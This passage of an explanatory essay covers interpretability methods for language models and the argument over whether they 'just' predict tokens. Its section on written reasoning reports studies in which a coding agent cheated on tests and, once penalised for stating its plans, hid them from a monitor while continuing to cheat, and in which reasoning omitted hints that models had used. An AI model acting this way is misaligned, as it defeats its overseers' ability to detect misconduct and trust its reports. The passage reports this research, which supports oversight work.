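The second term pushes most entries of h to zero. For the three features in two dimensions, h would have three entries, and the columns of D would ideally be the three directions. Researchers then label each entry by reading the texts that make it large. In 2024, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet this way. When its researchers raised the value of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost every reply.

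The strongest negative results came in 2025, when researchers compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Standard probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt missing from their training data. Probes that used a limited number of autoencoder features did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompt, and the team made research on autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested autoencoders on 113 datasets, including under conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce or mislabelled data. They found no consistent advantage over standard probes.

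Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features received automatic interpretability ratings about as high as those of features from trained models. A sensible label for a feature is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network learned the concept.

These results are evidence against using autoencoders to detect something a researcher can already define and label. They are weaker evidence against using them to find something unexpected, because a probe can only be trained to detect something the researcher has already chosen.

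### Tracing a computation

Finding features doesn't explain how one leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, with a method that their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes in detail:

1. They trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward parts, with 30 million features that are mostly inactive on any given text.
2. For a particular prompt, they copied the attention shares from the original model and added error terms wherever the replacement's activations differed from the original's.
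3. They calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output, removed the weak links, and grouped related features by hand.
4. They changed the corresponding activations in the original model to test the resulting diagram.

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" shows how the last step works. The diagram contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The diagram also showed a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but a memorised link between the two couldn't explain that result.

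To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The feature for this rule was also active in academic citations, where adding a journal's volume number to a base year gives the year of publication. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed one predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

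When the model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The researchers also inserted a planned word into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. The network had therefore learned to prepare for a later token, although it outputs one token at a time.

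Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and cover only a small part of what the model does. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The method takes the attention shares as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. In one of their examples, finding the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial link depended on this unexplained part of the computation.

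Some of the interventions are also weak tests. The technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen block, so some internal effects agree with the diagram by construction. The researchers consider changes in the model's output the best evidence, but some of those changes required unnaturally high activations, such as six times the normal level to turn antonyms into synonyms. The Dallas and addition results are convincing evidence for particular mechanisms, but they are far from a general account of the model.

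### Concepts the model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words a model might produce. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses backpropagation to measure how a small change to the running vector in a given block would affect the final running vector, at the same position and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each block. For a running vector h, the lens then gives

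softmax(output matrix × normalised Jh),

which ranks the words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "WARNING" while the model was still processing the message, whereas for 1,000 mg it gave "safe".

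*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", but when it continued the passage, it still wrote Spanish. Representations of this kind, which the researchers find with a tool called a lens, account for less than 10% of the variance in any block's activations. They seem to matter for answering questions and for reasoning in several steps, while much of the fluent writing depends on activity outside them.

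The lens can also show conflicts that don't appear in the reply. Gurnee and colleagues made the model begin its answer with an option it had previously rejected. The lens then ranked the word "BUT" highly, yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for the option. The lens also showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks, even when it was given ordinary requests for code.

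The lens handles only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions. Its results for roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. It also tends to leave out automatic processing. For instance, a model tracks the number of characters in a line, but this count appears in the lens only when a task requires the model to use it.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. The replication matters because Anthropic's researchers obtained the main results on Anthropic's own models. In a commentary that Anthropic invited, Nanda says he expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses but also to produce many false positives, and he doesn't think it will reliably flag everything important.

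### Written reasoning as evidence

A reasoning model's text may not explain how the model reached its answer, even though anybody can read it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The diagram for that conversation showed the two parallel paths instead. The training text contains many descriptions of the school method, so the model can learn to give that explanation without using the method.

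That explanation came after the answer. Reasoning written beforehand can affect the answer, but it may still leave out factors that influenced it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning revealed this only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

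These tests used hints that a model could follow without writing anything down. But when a problem needs too many steps for a single forward pass, the model has to write out intermediate results. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when the task required written reasoning. This kind of monitoring doesn't require a complete and honest account, as long as the text reveals the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

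Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model could read a programming agent's reasoning and catch the agent cheating on tests. The agent often stated its plan openly. When the researchers penalised such statements during training, the agent learned to leave them out and kept cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, so developers can't assume that newer models' reasoning will remain as informative.

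An openly stated plan to cheat is therefore good evidence of a problem, especially if the model's actions match the plan. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

### What the microprocessor study shows

In principle, the owner of a model can record every activation and repeat any experiment. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether such access is enough to understand a system. They applied standard methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, while it started up three video games. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check every conclusion.

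They first switched off each transistor in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped only one or two games, because they carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that those games happened to need while starting up. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

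Measuring the transistors' activity was misleading too. Some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. In a statistical summary of all the transistors' activity, the researchers did find the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. But none of these methods produced the description an engineering student would learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit.

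The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). He argued that a chip can run any number of programs on the same hardware, while in a brain the software is the hardware. Jonas and Kording also advise caution about generalising from chips to brains.

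*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* raises a more specific objection for language models by contrasting engineered layers with trained weights. A transistor has no particular relation to Donkey Kong, but training can make parts of a network correspond to things in the text. According to the essay, researchers can find these internal variables and sometimes use them to control behaviour, but they can't explain a network as completely as engineers can explain a chip.

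The criticism weakens direct predictions about language models based on the chip, but the study's warning about evidence still applies. The label "rabbit" on a feature could be as misleading as "Donkey Kong transistor" if researchers had tested the feature on only a few prompts. Testing it in very different settings reduces that risk. The feature for adding 6 and 9 passes this test fairly well, since it also worked in citations and was active in tables of astronomical measurements. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that they would have learned more from their experiments if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

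### Is the task to blame?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay on an online forum, argues that matrices get too much of the blame for making AI models hard to interpret. Human writing covers everything people can discuss, so any system that predicts it as well as GPT-4 must contain a great deal of structure. The essay predicts that a model of any other design would also be hard to interpret at first. It adds that matrices have practical advantages for researchers because they are digital files that anybody can copy and run in a fixed order. A network of artificial neurons firing at irregular times, or one stored in analogue hardware, would be harder even to measure.

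Researchers have fully worked out how some small transformers trained only on simple arithmetic produce their answers. Like larger models, these networks consist of matrices found by gradient descent, so neither the matrices nor the gradient descent makes a network impossible to understand.

But the complexity of the task can't be the only reason the behaviour is hard to explain. Children learn a short, exact method for adding two-digit numbers, but Claude 3.5 Haiku instead combined a rough estimate with a memorised table. A description of the task would not have revealed this. The task doesn't determine the weights either, since two networks related by a change of basis can compute the same function with numbers that look completely different.

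A network's form can also affect how hard it is to explain. In 2025, OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. For simple tasks, its researchers could isolate smaller and clearer circuits than in ordinary models with a similar loss. These sparse models were much less efficient to train and run, and far less capable than commercial ones. The experiment shows that developers can make small models easier to understand by giving up efficiency, but nobody has yet shown that this is practical for a model that predicts text as well as the largest ones.

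## Is the system "just" matrix multiplication or next-word prediction?

People who know how a language model works often describe it with the word "just". On the chip it just multiplies matrices, and in training it just learned to predict the next word. Some of them conclude that it can't reason or understand anything, whatever text it produces. Written out, the argument is:

1. A language model only multiplies matrices (or only predicts tokens).
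2. Multiplying matrices (or predicting tokens) is not reasoning or understanding.
3. So a language model doesn't reason or understand.

The first premise is slightly inaccurate. A network needs non-linear functions as well as matrix multiplication, and reinforcement learning trains it to earn rewards, not to predict existing text. These inaccuracies don't matter much, since a defender of the argument could say "simple numerical operations" or "choosing tokens" instead.

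The main problem is that "only" can mean two things. If it means that every elementary step is a numerical operation, the premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because many steps together can do what no single step does. A pocket calculator can add, for example, even though each of its transistors only switches on and off. If "only" means that no other description of the model is correct, the premise already assumes the conclusion.

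### Bender's argument about form and meaning

The linguist Emily Bender makes a stronger argument, about the training data rather than the arithmetic. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which links form to something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, even in principle. In their best-known example, a clever octopus taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't work out a useful answer. Bender told TIME that it is "expecting magic" to think a system can learn what isn't in its training data.

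*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its slogan, "stochastic parrot", which means a system that produces text people can interpret but has no knowledge of what the text means. Bender still held the view in two interviews, El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) and El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). She said that language models only manipulate form, and that readers imagine a mind behind the text by reflex because they're used to reading text written by people.

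The weak point of this argument is its assumption that text contains nothing about the world from which a system could learn, rather than the ambiguity of "only". *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers asked language models how similar various colours or musical notes are. Although the models had learned largely from text, their answers reproduced the colour wheel, and they rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as people do. Bender could reply that knowing that orange lies between red and yellow isn't the same as knowing what orange looks like. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether patterns of word use can amount to meaning, and philosophers disagree about that. The argument also fits text-only pretraining better than it fits current systems, which may have trained on images and on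 the results of running code.

Some of Bender's later claims are less careful. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which she said that a model's correct output is "just by chance" and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, but the small Qwen3 model described earlier was right 19.3% of the time after reinforcement learning. She may have meant that pretraining favours likely text, whether or not it is true. That is a fair point about pretraining, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers favours correct ones.

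Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, add that even flawless performance on a task wouldn't make a system intelligent. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a thought experiment that supports this view. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined "Blockhead", a machine that stores a prepared answer to anything a judge might ask, so it can pass for an adult human by looking up its replies. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead wouldn't be intelligent.

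A language model can't be a complete Blockhead. GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of only 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones for 175 billion weights to store separately. The model could still have memorised the answers to a particular test. Millière and Buckner therefore treat memorisation as the default explanation, which researchers have to rule out with new questions and with evidence about what happens inside the network. Bender and Inie's claim is harder to test, because if no performance could be evidence of intelligence, better performance can't refute the claim.

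### Shanahan's ladder

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare-bones language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Several readers took this as the deflationary argument, but in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects that reading and regrets the wording. He says he was asking when words like "belief" are appropriate, and wasn't making a claim about what models ultimately are.

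Shanahan's answer depends on how much of the system one considers. The bare-bones model is a network that takes in tokens and returns probabilities. He finds it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. Adding the generation loop and turn-taking produces a chatbot, which at least behaves in some way. People can loosely say that it "thinks" something, but it can't go to a pot and check whether there is water in it. For Shanahan, the word "belief" properly applies to creatures that find things out and then act differently. Image input, tools and a robot body each bring a system closer to doing that.

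Codex, which runs a command and chooses its next step based on the output, is already partway up this ladder. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), Shanahan and Beth Singler write that current models are "surely more than" stochastic parrots, though they see little reason to take a model's claims about its own consciousness seriously.

### Three replies to "just"

Millière and Buckner call it the Redescription Fallacy to argue that a system can't have some ability because its operations can be described in simpler, less flattering terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and a brain couldn't think, because it is a collection of neurons that fire. The argument is valid only with evidence that this kind of system inherently can't have the ability.

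A network with random weights multiplies matrices and outputs token probabilities just as a trained network does, but it can't add or translate. The low-level description is true of both networks, so it can't explain why only the trained one has these abilities.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that someone who wants a reductive description of a language model could call it a number cruncher instead of a next-token predictor. The usual reason for preferring "next-token predictor" is that training selected the weights for predicting tokens, and the number crunching was only the means. But later training selects the weights for answering questions and giving advice, so the same reason justifies describing the model as something that answers questions and gives advice.

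They compare language models with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started adding colours and moulds for children. WD-40 is a water displacer that many people use as a lubricant, but the authors found little sign that its makers ever improved it for that use, so they say it remains a water displacer. They argue that language models are like Play-Doh. This works as an argument about what a model is for, but is less useful for judging what a model can do, since a product designed to give good advice may still give bad advice.

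The same philosophers also compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact alone doesn't explain why the first can list pitchers but can't describe how to whisk an egg. A defender of "just" could reasonably answer that the two models learned from different text, but that explanation relies on more than the fact that they predict tokens.

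Scott Alexander makes this reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person solving an equation isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can choose celibacy. So the pressure that shaped a system doesn't describe how the system works. Alexander's example from a language model is predicting line breaks, which is itself a next-token task. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in six dimensions and makes comparisons by rotating such curves, a method that nobody could have deduced from the training objective.

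Alexander goes further and suggests that at the level of thought, people and models both do "good, normal" mathematics. The evolution analogy doesn't support this, because it doesn't show which procedure training produced. Circuit tracing found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers in a way quite unlike the school method. Alexander also draws on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensations, and calls its likeness to next-token prediction very close but not exact. The reply would work without that theory.

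These replies show that the deflationary argument is invalid, but its conclusion could still be true. The replies apply equally well to the claim that a spreadsheet is "just" arithmetic, so they are not evidence that a model reasons. That evidence has to come from tests of the model's behaviour and internal workings.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave a standard way of keeping such descriptions apart. In 1982 he proposed that researchers should study any system that processes information at three levels:

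- The **computational** level describes the problem that the system solves. A cash register adds prices, and the rules of arithmetic explain why the order of the items doesn't affect the total.
- The **algorithmic** level describes the procedure. One register might add in decimal digits and another in binary.
- The **implementation** level describes the physical realisation, such as gears or transistors.

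A level in this sense describes the whole system, whereas an abstraction layer is a part of it. Someone can know what problem a system solves without knowing the procedure it uses, and many physical devices can carry out the same procedure.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. They start at the computational level with the training objective, because people wrote it down and understand it well. They borrow methods from psychology for the algorithmic level, such as inferring a procedure from the errors it causes. The implementation level covers artificial neurons and experiments that alter their activations.

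In the 2026 preprint *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that "pattern matching" describes the task fairly accurately but explains almost nothing about the algorithm. Kelly compares this to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river has the tributaries it has. Kelly considers the algorithmic level the poorly understood one and thinks no existing account explains the system at that level.

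The levels overlap. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, because the weights are both the stored procedure and the parts that carry it out. Kelly also counts the parallel hardware as part of the implementation level, while Ku and colleagues focus mostly on the network. Some cognitive scientists want an extra level, and others doubt that every behaviour can be explained by a problem it solves. Physical details can also change a model's output. In one case, the batch size on a server changed what a model wrote about Richard Feynman's birthplace.

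This is a good objection to studying one level in isolation. The levels are still useful, because the training objective, the procedure and the chip's rounding explain different things.

### What one forward pass can't compute

Some low-level facts do support conclusions about ability. For example, a transformer has a fixed number of blocks, which limits what it can compute in a single pass. Theorists make this limit precise by comparing the transformer with a circuit of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the number of steps from input to output stays fixed however long the input is, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that answer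 without intermediate tokens tend to place them inside TC⁰.

*Let Me Think!* (2025) gives an example of what this probably rules out. Suppose the input lists the direct connections between railway stations, and the question is whether a passenger can get from one station to another. Under standard but unproven assumptions of complexity theory, no TC⁰ circuits can answer this question for maps of every size, so a transformer can't answer it in one pass either. A particular model might still handle every map with 20 stations and fail on larger ones.

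Making the network wider doesn't help much. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that with a fixed number of blocks, a transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the input's length. Letting the number of blocks grow with the logarithm of that length is enough to solve the railway problem. Intuitively, this works because each stage can double the distance covered. If one stage finds all pairs of stations one stop apart, the next can find pairs up to two stops apart, and the one after that up to four. Ten doublings cover 1,024 stops, and twenty cover more than a million.

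Generating intermediate tokens loosens the limit because the model can write down which stations it has reached and continue from there in the next pass. The table combines results from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and the summary of earlier work in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute in principle |
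|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer program can compute |

In the proofs for the last two rows, the transformer imitates a simple computer. The tokens record the computer's state and memory, and each pass through the transformer carries out the next step.

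These results are idealised because they allow texts of any length and, in some cases, numbers that become more precise as the input grows. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 paper for the claim that transformers with fixed precision, which includes every real one, can't compute everything. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who analysed the effect of intermediate tokens in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also warn that such proofs only show that suitable weights exist, and that training may not find them.

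Experiments with older models fit the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a model with 6 billion weights that solved 20.6% of a set of school-level word problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning to give just the answer. In another experiment, writing intermediate steps raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. The limit on a single pass may not be the only reason, since small written steps are also easier to predict.

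The deflationary argument lacked evidence that a token predictor is inherently incapable of reasoning. The theory shows that a model can't solve some problems in a single pass, but it doesn't show such a limit for a model that can write as much as it needs. If reasoning means carrying out a suitable procedure step by step, repeated next-token prediction can do it in principle. The theory doesn't show whether understanding requires more than carrying out the right procedure.

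### Improbable answers

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a system trained to predict text should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely string, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. When the model is unsure of the answer, it favors the more common string.

Suppose a model has to count the letters in a list. What it has extracted from the list makes 29 ten times as likely as 30, but 30 is 20 times as common in text. Combining the two favours the wrong answer by two to one. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models literally do this calculation.)

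GPT-4's results matched the prediction. Ku and colleagues report that it counted correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. It correctly decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. Accuracy depended little on how common the input was.

McCoy and colleagues then tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It often did better than the other models, with an especially large improvement at swapping the order of certain words, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. On ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely, which suggests that those cases were harder for it.

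Models released since then have gone through much more reinforcement learning, so these numbers are poor evidence of how large the effect is in 2026. A model that can run code can avoid the effect by using a program to shift each letter by three places, since the program works equally well whether or not the text makes sense.

### Choosing a level

A practical way to choose between true descriptions of a system is to prefer the one that predicts what it will do in new cases and what would change its behavior. GPT-4's trouble with lists of 29 letters is a test case. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4's procedure, so the middle row of the table is a hypothesis.

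| Level | Description | Prediction for new cases | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | Training favoured likely text, and 30 is more common than 29 | Errors on other tasks with unlikely answers | Training that rewards correct counts, including uncommon ones |
| Procedure used | A rough estimate of the length, combined with a preference for common numbers | Wrong counts close to the right one, and more errors on longer lists | Asking the model to number each letter as it goes |
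| Physical realisation | Matrix products with rounded results | An occasional change of answer when two numbers are almost tied | Nothing specific to 29, since finer rounding wouldn't favour it |

The top row best predicts where the model fails. McCoy and colleagues used it to predict trouble with ciphers as well as counting before they ran the tests. The middle row is more useful to somebody who needs a correct count today, and its predictions could turn out to be wrong. The bottom row is true but explains almost none of the difference between 97% and 17%, because the chip does the same kinds of operation for both lists.

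Describing the system as matrix multiplication is more useful for explaining why the same prompt can get different replies at temperature zero, because the differences come from rounding and batch size rather than the training objective.
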